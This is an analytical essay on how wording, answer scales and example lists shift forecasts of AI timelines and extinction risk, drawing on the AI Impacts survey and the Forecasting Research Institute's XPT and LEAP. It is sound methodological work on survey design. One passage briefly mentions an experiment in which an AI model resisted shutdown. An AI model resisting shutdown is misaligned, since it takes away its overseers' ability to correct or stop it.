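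Asking researchers for probabilities at fixed years led to a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task after 34 years, while asking for years at fixed probabilities led to a 50% chance after 17. The raw answers differ in the same direction. With fixed years, the median probability for 20 years was 30%. With fixed probabilities, the median time to a 50% chance was 20 years. The same date therefore got 30% or 50%, a difference of 0.85 in log-odds, depending only on whether researchers were asked for the probability or the year.

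A difference in meaning can't explain this, because the definition of the milestone was identical. Carelessness may explain part of it. About 200 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the deadline got later, which is impossible, but the AI Impacts team removed those answers before calculating the results.

AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid jobs showed the same pattern in 2016 as AI experts did, so expertise doesn't seem to be the problem either. Nobody knows which version of the question gives more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

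The effect also appears in forecasts about ordinary jobs. When people were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, their median probability that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 was 50%. When they were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, about 85% of them put the 50% date in 2043 or earlier. Absurdity bias and fiction anchoring are poor explanations for this gap, because machines that do retail sales are neither very strange nor familiar as film villains. This matters for anyone who uses reworded questions to look for those biases, because a mention of robots could move experts' estimates this much and still have no more effect than swapping years for probabilities in a question about shop staff.

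Some conclusions hold in either format. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was sooner than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. Any distortion from each format seems to have been present in both surveys, so researchers' expected dates really did move closer. If the wording stays the same, a survey may show which way opinion is moving even when its dates can't be trusted.

Some changes of wording have no detectable effect. When the AI Impacts team asked how much society should prioritise research on AI safety, half the respondents saw an extra example of such research, on measuring and reducing bias in AI models. The two halves gave statistically indistinguishable answers, even though the extra example might have appealed to people who care more about discrimination than extinction. About 70% of all respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority.

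### The extinction questions

Each respondent was also due to get one of three questions about extinction, near the end of the survey. All of them began "What probability do you put on" and contained the phrase "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a deadline:

| What the question added | People | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
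|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", and at the end "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The largest shift between medians is 0.75 in log-odds, compared with 3.0 between tasks and occupations.

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the question about control describes a narrower event and should get lower answers, but it got higher ones. The medians were also 10% and 5% in 2022, when about 150 people answered each version. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

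Naming a cause may have made extinction easier to picture, as adding an invasion of Poland seems to have done for the forecasters of Cold War politics. Or people who read only about "AI advances" may not have thought of loss of control, and so answered too low. Some people may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans couldn't control AI. The comparison shows that the answers are inconsistent, but not which median to correct.

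The inconsistency is also smaller than it appears from the medians. The share of people who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, but that took it past half, so the median moved from one round number, 5%, to the next, 10%.

The people who saw the deadline gave lower answers on average, as they should have, though their median was still 5%. The small difference is reasonable if most of them think the danger would come this century.

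Earlier in the survey, nearly everyone also answered a broader question, in which they had to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will exist at some point, then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, and 38% of people gave 10% or more. One might have expected higher answers, since people were assuming that very capable machines would exist. Perhaps dividing up 100% reminded them of the other possible outcomes. Or perhaps some of them don't think permanent disempowerment would be extremely bad, like the attendee of the Summit on Existential Security who made that point about the summit's own question.

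The similar medians are some evidence that a figure of around 5% doesn't depend on the wording of one question. But all three extinction questions used the same central phrase and asked for percentages, so they didn't test other answer scales, such as odds. About half of the respondents had rated a list of worrying scenarios before these questions, and the medians above combine them with the rest. The team also varied the wording of the extinction questions less than that of the questions about dates, so the results don't show that beliefs about extinction are firmer than beliefs about automation.

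A safer conclusion is that these differences in wording explain very little of why one AI researcher says 1% and another says 50%. Answers to the same question varied widely, with standard deviations between 22 and 26 percentage points. Based on the means and standard deviations, the choice of version accounts for less than 1% of the total variation in answers.

### Whether the survey presupposes the danger

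Comparing slightly different wordings can't reveal a problem they all share. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks the survey has such a problem, and he declined to take part after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes him as saying that many of the questions come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thinks almost any answer to those questions could be made to support an alarming conclusion. He would prefer a careful analysis of each risk, and doubts that most respondents do one before answering.

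His objection could mean that the survey attracts people who are already worried, or that it makes the people who take it sound more worried than they are. Grace's reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* is strongest on the first possibility. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered them $50 each and got answers from 15%. Of the people who answered anything, 95% reached the final page, so few can have left in protest at the word "extinction".

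That leaves the 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing, as Dietterich may have done. Even if every one of them would have given extremely bad outcomes less than 5%, the headline result would barely change. The share of people giving 5% or more would drop from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%.

The thousands who never opened the survey are harder to assess. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers, and she suspects that the people who reply are more junior. Prominent researchers did reply less often, and those with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average. But their opinions were similar, with 59% giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among people with twenty or more years in their field, the figure was 48%. Mitchell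 also objected that the team left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and no analysis of the replies can show what researchers at those conferences would have said.

Most of the respondents don't seem to be activists. Only about 10% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. In a separate question to 671 of them, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace's best evidence is that people who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, at most in a few conversations, gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the median for all respondents.

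This is a good answer to the charge that worried people produced the result by signing up in large numbers, but a weak one to the charge that the questions suggest the danger. People who have never thought about a subject have no settled view to report, so they are the most likely to take a hint from the question. If someone who can't remember considering the matter says 5%, that may be a rough judgment based on knowledge of AI, or it may be what a polite person writes when a researcher asks about something that sounds unlikely but serious.

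Dietterich's point about the assumption of very capable machines is weaker. The three extinction questions don't contain that assumption, and their mean answers were higher than the mean for the question that does. If the assumption inflated the answers to that question, something else lowered them by more.

The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part and later regretted it, complaining that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Specifying a mechanism would make the answers easier to interpret but might not lower them, since the one version that named a broad mechanism, the failure to control AI, got the highest answers.

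A better test of whether the questions suggest the danger would vary what people think about beforehand. The survey's anonymised data are public and already allow such a test, because only about half of the respondents first rated the list of worrying scenarios, which ran from misinformation to a powerful AI system with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe. If the people who rated the list gave higher estimates of extinction than the rest, that would support Dietterich. A stronger test would first ask people to list the most important effects they expect from AI, and count how many mention a catastrophe unprompted.

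The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* similarly objects that LEAP made its experts choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 without letting them reject all three. An expert who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes would have to pick it anyway. Offering a "none of these" option to a random half of the panel would show how many experts this affects.

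### Fictional cues, which nobody varied

No version of the AI Impacts questions mentions a film, a robot or a machine that turns on its makers, and none includes an instruction to ignore such things. The tests therefore provide no direct evidence about fiction anchoring.

The steady median of 5% isn't evidence against fiction anchoring or absurdity bias either. Random assignment gives every group the same share of people who grew up watching *The Terminator*. If the film raised their estimates, it raised them equally in each group, so comparing the groups wouldn't reveal the effect. All three extinction questions are also about the end of human power, so someone who dismisses that idea because it sounds ridiculous will dismiss it in every version.

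A survey could test for fiction anchoring by adding a sentence before the question without changing the question itself. One group would read that films such as *The Terminator* have made the subject famous, and another would read a sentence of the same length about academic conferences. Mentioning the film in the question, as in "a *Terminator*-style takeover", would change the event people are estimating, so the groups' answers would no longer be comparable. A third group could read that the risk has nothing to do with films, to test whether this denial, which many specialists offer, reduces anchoring. With 2,778 respondents, each group would have about 926 people, which would give a good chance of detecting a change of six or seven percentage points in the share who estimate the risk at 10% or more.

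A test for absurdity bias would have to keep the event the same while changing how strange it sounds. One version could describe machines ruling over humanity for ever, and another could describe AI systems permanently making the decisions that governments and armies make now, with no way for people to regain that power. Both versions would need the same precise definition of the event. Otherwise, a sceptic who gave the plainer version a higher probability could say that it described a milder future.

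## Changing the answer scale and the examples

When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, and showed them the odds of some rare events, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million. No wording change in the AI Impacts survey had an effect anywhere near that large.

### What the institute asked

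The survey accompanied the XPT, the institute's 2022 tournament. The institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In a post written with the institute, Williams describes them as largely from the UK and the US. Their median estimates were 5% for the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

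The institute then sent people from the same sample a follow-up survey. It listed ten events with their odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked people to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe. The medians were:

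| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

People usually quote the figures for extinction from any cause, sometimes in arguments about AI, where a reader could easily mistake them for estimates of AI risk.

Respondents' estimates of the total risk were far lower when they gave odds than when they gave percentages, but the share they attributed to AI barely changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when they gave percentages and 50% when they gave odds.

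Neither total looks right if the risk stays constant. Humanity would last more than a billion years on average with a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction every 78 years, while a typical mammal species lasts about a million. It would last only about 1,600 years on average with a 5% chance, but it has already survived for roughly 300,000. Someone who thinks new technology has made this century unusually dangerous can still defend 5%. The 1 in 15 million figure is harder to defend, even for someone who thinks AI is harmless, because it also includes the risk from nuclear war and pandemics.

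### Why percentage points hide the change

Drops from 10% to 5% and from 5% to 1 in 15 million are both about five percentage points, but in log-odds the first is 0.75 and the second is 13.6. Justifying the second drop would take evidence about 790,000 times as likely if humanity survives as if it doesn't. Nearly twenty heads in a row would be about equally strong evidence that a coin has two heads.

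Percentage points do correctly measure the change in expected deaths. In a world of eight billion people, lowering the chance of extinction from 10% to 5% reduces expected deaths from 800 million to 400 million. Lowering it from 5% to 1 in 15 million removes almost exactly another 400 million. But the first drop leaves half of the original danger, while the second leaves about 530 expected deaths, and no government would reorganise its technology policy around a risk of that size.

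### The scale or the examples?

The follow-up survey changed both the answer scale and the information people saw, so it can't show which change lowered the estimates. Respondents were also answering for the second time. Someone who has already said 5%, and then gets a list of very rare events from the same researchers, may suspect that they thought 5% was too high.

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* argued about the cause, and one blamed the scale. People usually hear percentages for things like elections, where the chances lie between 5% and 95%, and odds for things like lotteries. Someone who only wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" might write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for odds.

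Another commenter suspected that the examples affected the answers and proposed a test. One group would see the rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would see odds, but only for fairly common events, the rarest being a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. If the first group gave much lower answers, the examples must matter. If the two groups gave similar answers, the scale and the examples might both have strong effects that cancelled each other out.

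A design with six groups avoids this problem. The institute's survey filled only two of the six cells, at opposite corners:

| Examples shown | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Not asked |
| Common events only | Not asked | Not asked |
| Common and rare events | Not asked | 1 in 15 million |

Each person would answer only once, in a randomly chosen cell. Comparing the two columns within a row would show the effect of the scale, and comparing the rows within a column would show the effect of the examples. With 912 people, each cell would have 152, which is ample to detect an effect even a small fraction of this size.

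An earlier study of everyday hazards suggests that both the answer scale and the examples would matter. In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015), Persoskie and Downs had people estimate the likelihood of various hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". In all three experiments, the scale strongly affected the estimates, and equally so whether or not people could see the likelihoods of other risks for comparison. Seeing those comparisons tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but changed estimates for more likely hazards less.

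That is some support for showing examples, since it suggests they don't simply lower every answer. It doesn't show whether they improved the estimates of extinction risk. The examples may have corrected a gross overestimate if the true risk is tiny, or led people to abandon a reasonable answer if it is several per cent.

Some respondents may also have misunderstood the odds scale. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing risks in the "1 in x" format because readers may think a larger x means a larger risk, for example that 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. A respondent who made this mistake might enter a huge X to express a huge danger. A survey could help respondents catch the error by showing "1 in 1,000, or 0.1%" as soon as someone enters 1,000, and letting them change the answer.

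Percentages have problems too, because they can conflict with people's verbal answers. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* describes two surveys of American adults. In one, which offered verbal answers, an estimated 66% of the population thought AI was "not at all likely" to cause extinction. In the other, which asked for the percentage chance by 2100, the median was 15%. If both surveys measured the same opinions, at least 16% of the population would call extinction "not at all likely" and also give it a chance of 15% or more. The surveys took place at different times and may not have set the same deadline, so some of the difference could be real. But Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, recalls a similar case in Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024), a podcast interview. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told a journalist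 that she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction. When the journalist asked whether that meant a zero chance, she said it was maybe 15%.

Getting the same percentage repeatedly doesn't solve this problem. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) also found a US median of 5% for human extinction this century, so the institute's 5% was probably not a fluke of its sample. But people could be consistently using "5%" to mean "small".

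### When an example helps and when it anchors

Karger demonstrated how an example can help by asking his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that allergies to stings were probably more common than deadly lightning strikes and raised her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the true figure was around 1 in 50,000.

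The example raised her estimate instead of lowering it, and it worked because she could compare the two dangers. A coin toss or a future president can't be compared with AI in that way. Those examples can teach people how small one in ten million is, which is useful if Karger is right that people who give a low probability often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. But people may also infer from them what kind of answer the researchers expect.

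Changing the list of examples is one way to tell whether it teaches people to use the scale or anchors their answers. Someone who has learned to use the scale should give roughly the same answer whether the rarest example is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10,000. When the institute removed the lowest examples from the list it showed the public, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger said they might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or might be trying to say that the risk was very low. Either way, their number depended on where the list ended, so it should not go into a cost-benefit calculation.

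### Would experts move as far?

As of Karger's September 2024 interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or specialists. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity on the tournament's announcement, expected their answers to change less than the public's. Most of the specialists already had considered views about these risks, so the question would influence them less. Superforecasters should also be more comfortable with probabilities than the average graduate.

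The tournament's results support this for superforecasters. They answered in percentages and still gave medians of 0.074% for extinction from nuclear war and 0.01% for extinction from engineered pathogens. They were therefore willing to go well below 1%, and they chose a higher number for AI, 0.38%, when they could have given a lower one. LEAP's median expert also gave a low number, 0.08%, for an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow.

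But a smaller drop than the public's could still be large. The commenter who blamed the scale pointed out that superforecasters' estimates might fall by a factor of a thousand and experts' by a factor of ten thousand. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI would then become about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000. People who are good at estimating ordinary probabilities also aren't necessarily good at estimating tiny ones. According to Karger, most of the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions where the true probability lies between 20% and 80%.

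The argument about considered views applies less to the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, since few of them had thought much about the subject. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Katja Grace addresses the worry that they say "5%" when they mean far less. She argues that a person whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%. Her argument is weakened by the answers of the institute's public respondents, who gave a median of 5% to one question and close to zero to a later, different one, and who may never have had a "real guess" to round off.

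Grace's next argument is better. If researchers who answer 5% mean less than 1%, it is unclear what the many who answer 10% or 50% mean. It would be strange if they also meant a minuscule number, and almost as strange if researchers' true estimates included many above 10% and hardly any near 5%. Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% probably stand for tiny fractions of a per cent, but replacing them with those fractions would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

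Grace also argues that if encountering rare events made people permanently abandon high estimates, those who had thought longest about AI should give the lowest ones, because they would have encountered such events along the way. But researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher estimates. This is evidence against the high estimates being a simple mistake that more thought corrects, although people who find the danger plausible are also more likely to keep thinking about it. Grace notes that she knows of only one survey that has found such an extreme effect, and that even if others find it, the lower answers need not be more accurate.

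### Ways to elicit very small probabilities

Karger suggests testing several ways of asking about rare events whose frequencies are known, such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators, to see which gets the most accurate answers. Researchers could then move gradually towards harder questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now, where past frequencies still help but new technology might change the rate. In 2024 Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind with the institute. Some elicitation methods were producing more accurate forecasts, but Karger warned that the team had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people and the result might not hold up.

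Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, writes that estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable because people mostly treat very unlikely events as having zero probability, but give them too much weight once asked about them. The institute therefore planned to pay top forecasters for good performance, check whether their judgments of tiny probabilities contradicted one another, and test their accuracy in simulated worlds where the researchers would know the true probabilities.

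Another proposal was to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison value, such as the chance of a lightning strike. The wheel of fortune experiment used the same kind of question to create anchoring. The proposal could still work if the researchers picked the first comparison value at random for each person, because they could then measure how much it affected the final answer.

Stan Pinsent, replying to Morris, suggested a method that doesn't depend on how much people know about lightning. Forecasters would first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. They would have to decide between one in a hundred and one in a million before choosing between 2% and 3%. Ending the list of ranges too early could still bias the answers, as the institute's shortened list of examples seems to have biased them.

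Some errors may come from how forecasters interpret the event rather than from the answer scale. Vasco Grilo, another reader, noted that the tournament's definition of extinction required humanity to shrink to about 5,000 people, a loss of 99.99994% of the population. He guessed that many forecasters were estimating the chance of losing between 99% and 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million survivors. Asking separately about several levels of loss would show whether forecasters distinguish between them.

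### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

Scenarios can act as anchors too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* presents three scenarios for 2030. In the published results, slow progress received 28% and rapid progress 23%, which left about half for moderate progress.

In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the survey's slow scenario was very ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and can make a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major label's. Household robots can make coffee and load the dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard wanted the lowest option to describe something close to stagnation, and worried that calling so much progress "slow" would anchor experts to high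 expectations. In December, Bouchard added that users of the forecasting website Metaculus, who tend to expect rapid progress, did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

By late 2026, AI agents could complete many programming tasks of that length, so that part of the scenario was less ambitious than it had seemed to Bouchard. But this doesn't rule out anchoring, because an anchor can pull people towards a figure that turns out to be right.

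Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that the question asked which scenario would match reality best, so someone who expected stagnation could choose "slow". He trusted the panel to understand this. He said more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers more careless, and other questions in the survey allowed for very little progress. Some panel members thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, added that the experts can't have thought the slow scenario required very much progress, since they gave it only 28%.

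Bouchard answered that a figure of 95% for slow progress could equally have been cited as proof that the experts had seen through the framing. If any result could be used to show that the question was unbiased, the actual result is not evidence either way. Bouchard is right. Tereick's argument is also doubtful because people who are unsure often spread their answers across whatever options they are given, which would itself keep the figure for slow progress low.

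Giving half the panel an extra option for stagnation could show how the experts understood the original question. If they understood it as Murphy hoped, the new option should take its share almost entirely from "slow". If the figures for moderate and rapid progress also fell, the original three options had been pushing expectations up. Murphy said the institute was including framing tests in LEAP and would publish more about them.

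Bouchard also cited the fall from 5% to 1 in 15 million as proof that framing can have enormous effects. Murphy objected that this was mainly a problem of measuring small probabilities, and he was right that a figure like 23% is much less prone to such a drop. Bouchard's other example, the AI Impacts forecasts for "tasks" and "occupations", was more relevant, because that survey also covered the pace of progress and the answers were well above one in a million.

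The clearest mistake was that the institute asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, but reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast, where a forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress turns out to be rapid and 10% to choose it otherwise. The average expected vote share for "rapid" is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, and the single most likely share is 10%. Neither matches the expert's 20%. The vote share and the probability are sure to match only if the whole panel will vote for whichever scenario comes true.

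The institute asked about votes because nobody will be able to look up in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", whereas the institute can score the forecasts against the panel's verdict. Murphy at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, arguing that a crowd's verdict is a reasonable stand-in for the truth. But one of the survey's forecasters admitted in the comments that they had misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes.

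By 2 December the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The error concerned one of 18 questions, and Karger maintained that it had no large effect on the report's findings. Even after the correction, though, readers can't tell what the experts believed on this question. Some presumably predicted the vote and others gave their own probability of rapid progress, and an answer such as "23%" doesn't show which they meant. Asking for both numbers would have distinguished the two, though it would have made the survey slightly longer.

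## What a changed answer reveals about belief

Suppose an AI researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% in March. In September the same researcher answers a reworded version of the question and says 12%, although nothing important has happened in between. It is tempting to conclude that the researcher has no real opinion, or that one of the wordings set off a bias. But there are at least five explanations, and a tester could check each of them:

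| Explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| A stable belief, reported with error | Repeat each question: answers to one wording scatter around one value, and a new wording moves everyone by about the same amount |
| A belief made up when asked | Ask for reasons: people with reasons on both sides move most |
| A range of credences, from which the wording picks a point | Ask for a range: both answers lie inside it |
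| Two different questions understood | Ask for a paraphrase: people who describe the same event give the same answer |
| A stable belief, adjusted for the audience | Make answers anonymous, or take bets: the shift shrinks |

More than one of these can be true of the same person. An ordinary framing-variation test can't distinguish them, because each person sees only one version. The tester needs to ask the same people both versions, far enough apart that few remember their first answer, and add extra questions.

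### A stable belief that people report badly

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, retells a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." If the first umpire's view holds for beliefs, the researcher has a definite credence and misreads it slightly when asked.

Random slips would mostly cancel out in a large group, so they can't explain why one randomly assigned group gives higher answers than another. To produce that difference, each wording would have to push answers in a particular direction. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities*, found an error of this kind when they asked older Americans without dementia for the percentage chance that they would develop it. People who said their first answer was rounded or approximate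 could replace it with an exact number or a range. Among those who had an exact number in mind, first answers tended to be too high when that number was very small and too low when it was large.

*Precise or Imprecise Probabilities* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2022), the published version of the study, treats the second answer as the person's true probability. This is an assumption, because a follow-up question can also distort answers. If AI experts make the same error, some who say 2% believe the probability is lower. The error might also explain some of the public's drop from 5% to 1 in 15 million, but only a small part.

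If the researcher has a stable belief, repeated answers should scatter around 3% for the March question and around 12% for the September question. The new wording should also shift the researcher's colleagues by a similar amount in log-odds, so that the most worried person under one wording is still among the most worried under the other. A tester who found this pattern could convert answers from one wording to the other, but still wouldn't know which was closer to what people believe.

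### A belief that people make up when asked

Much research on political opinion supports the last umpire's view. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes interviews in which Americans answered the same questions twice, six months apart. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

Their explanation is that most people have no ready-made opinion on most issues. People have a mixture of reasons to favour one side or the other, and they answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. One teacher told an interviewer that the government should spend more because schools were in crisis. A month later, the teacher wanted spending cuts because the government was too big, and didn't mention schools. In a Cold War survey, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% said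 so if they had just been asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. The earlier question presumably made people think about fairness, so neither figure is an imprecise measure of one true public opinion.

An AI researcher could easily be in the teacher's position. A question about losing control of AI might bring to mind an experiment in which a model resisted shutdown, while a question about "AI advances" might bring to mind a useful coding assistant. Both examples are relevant, but the researcher thinks of only one before answering.

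Repeated questioning doesn't settle whether people are answering from the first consideration that comes to mind or reporting a fixed belief badly. In the first case, someone whose considerations are 80% on one side will take that side about 80% of the time. Over many interviews, their answers will scatter around a stable centre, just as they would if they had a fixed belief.

It is more informative to find out which people change their answers. If people form answers from the reasons they have in mind, those with reasons on both sides should change their answers most, whereas a faulty scale should affect everyone. In a 1987 study, Zaller and Feldman asked people to talk through three political questions in two interviews a month apart. When a person's comments were evenly divided, their answer stayed the same 50% to 63% of the time, depending on the question and the interview method. When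 all the comments pointed one way, it stayed the same 73% to 96% of the time. The evenly divided groups had only 7 to 16 people each, and some of the comments were explanations of answers people had just given, so the method itself creates part of this link.

Asking experts how sure they are may not reveal the problem. Signs of conflict within a single interview hardly predicted whether someone would change their answer, because people often saw only one side at a time. The teacher was emphatic in the first interview and showed no sign of conflict in either.

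Betting real money doesn't reliably prevent inconsistent answers either. Slovic describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino in which people considered two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. One gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one put a higher price on the riskier one. Naming a price seems to have drawn their attention to the size of the prize.

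Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit this result. They designed experiments to deal with thirteen possible objections, including one experiment with special incentives, but the reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent. People forecasting human extinction can't get that kind of practice. These experiments measured preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about credences, but they show that people can take a question seriously and still give an answer that depends on how they were asked.

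If an expert forms a credence only when asked, better questions can't uncover an existing number. Slovic quotes a recommendation that survey designers work like architects, who build something defensible, rather than like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. For AI risk, this would mean showing experts the main considerations on both sides before asking for a number. If their answers then differ less between wordings, that supports the idea that each wording had brought to mind only part of what they knew.

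### A range of credences instead of a number

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga describes a stranger on the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Elga offers 18%, 54% and 91% as possible answers, and none of them seems better supported than the others.

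Many philosophers think the evidence in such cases justifies only an imprecise credence, a degree of belief better described by a set of probabilities than by any single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise probability. If the members of the researcher's committee put the probability of AI catastrophe at anywhere from 2% to 20%, they all think a catastrophe is less likely than a coin landing heads. But they disagree about whether it is more likely than drawing the one winning ticket out of ten, so the researcher has no opinion on that. Both 3% and 12% are then fair answers, and the researcher could switch between them without changing their mind.

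Having an imprecise belief is different from having a precise credence and not knowing exactly what it is. More careful questions might help someone identify a precise credence, but if the belief itself is imprecise, there is no exact number to find.

The obvious test is to ask people for a range, ideally in a separate session. If the wording only affects which point in a range people report, both of a person's answers should lie inside their range, and people with narrow ranges should hardly change their answers. In the dementia study, nearly half of the respondents gave a range when they had the chance. The median width was 20 percentage points, and about a tenth of the ranges were at least 80 points wide. More educated people were more likely to have imprecise probabilities, so the imprecision isn't just a sign of difficulty with numbers.

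However, Giustinelli and colleagues also found that a sizeable share of these people gave a range that left out their own first answer. This group can't simply have picked their first answer from the range they reported a moment later. They may have misreported the first number, or they may have made up the range on the spot as well.

Bets can also reveal a range of credences. Someone whose credence runs from 2% to 20% might pay at most 2 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, but refuse to sell the same ticket for less than 20 cents. This gap alone is weak evidence of a range, because someone with a precise credence may also bid low and ask high to get a better deal.

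### A different question, or a different audience

People sometimes change their answer because they think the question is about a different event. In a survey of people working on long-term AI risk, one respondent gave a 50% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The respondent added that this included futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI, and that on a narrower reading the answer would be more like 15%. Without that comment, anyone comparing the 50% with a colleague's 15% would have seen a disagreement that might not exist.

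A tester can ask people to describe in their own words what would have to happen for the event to count. If misunderstanding caused the shift in answers, the shift should disappear among people who describe the same event, and a precise definition should remove most of it among everyone else.

Paraphrasing a question won't catch people who understand it but answer a different one. Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* (2012) reports on research by David Gal and Derek Rucker into a bias that arises when people are frustrated by what a survey leaves out. An expert who thinks the public should worry about present harms, but is asked only about extinction, might enter a very low number as a protest. Asking a random half of the experts about present harms first would show whether a chance to express that concern changes their estimates of extinction risk.

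Other people know what they believe but hesitate to say it. One participant in an August 2020 survey of researchers working on AI safety and long-term strategy later recalled feeling odd about giving 65% to things they expected respected colleagues to put at only 10%. They worried about making themselves or their community look weird. They gave the 65% anyway, believing the survey was anonymous, but a less confident person might have written 30%. Social pressure can also raise estimates, since someone surrounded by alarmed colleagues might feel silly saying 1%.

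Wording can affect this pressure by suggesting which answers are respectable. One survey of AI safety researchers offered fourteen possible answers below 10% and only two above 90%. Someone who believed 95% could still say so, but the list made that answer look eccentric.

If social pressure causes the shift, it should be larger when experts give their names than when they are anonymous. Existing surveys can't show this reliably. One anonymised survey of AI safety researchers got higher estimates than most of those given publicly, but three earlier anonymised surveys got much lower ones. The surveys also asked different people slightly different questions. A proper test would randomly assign experts to answer anonymously or by name.

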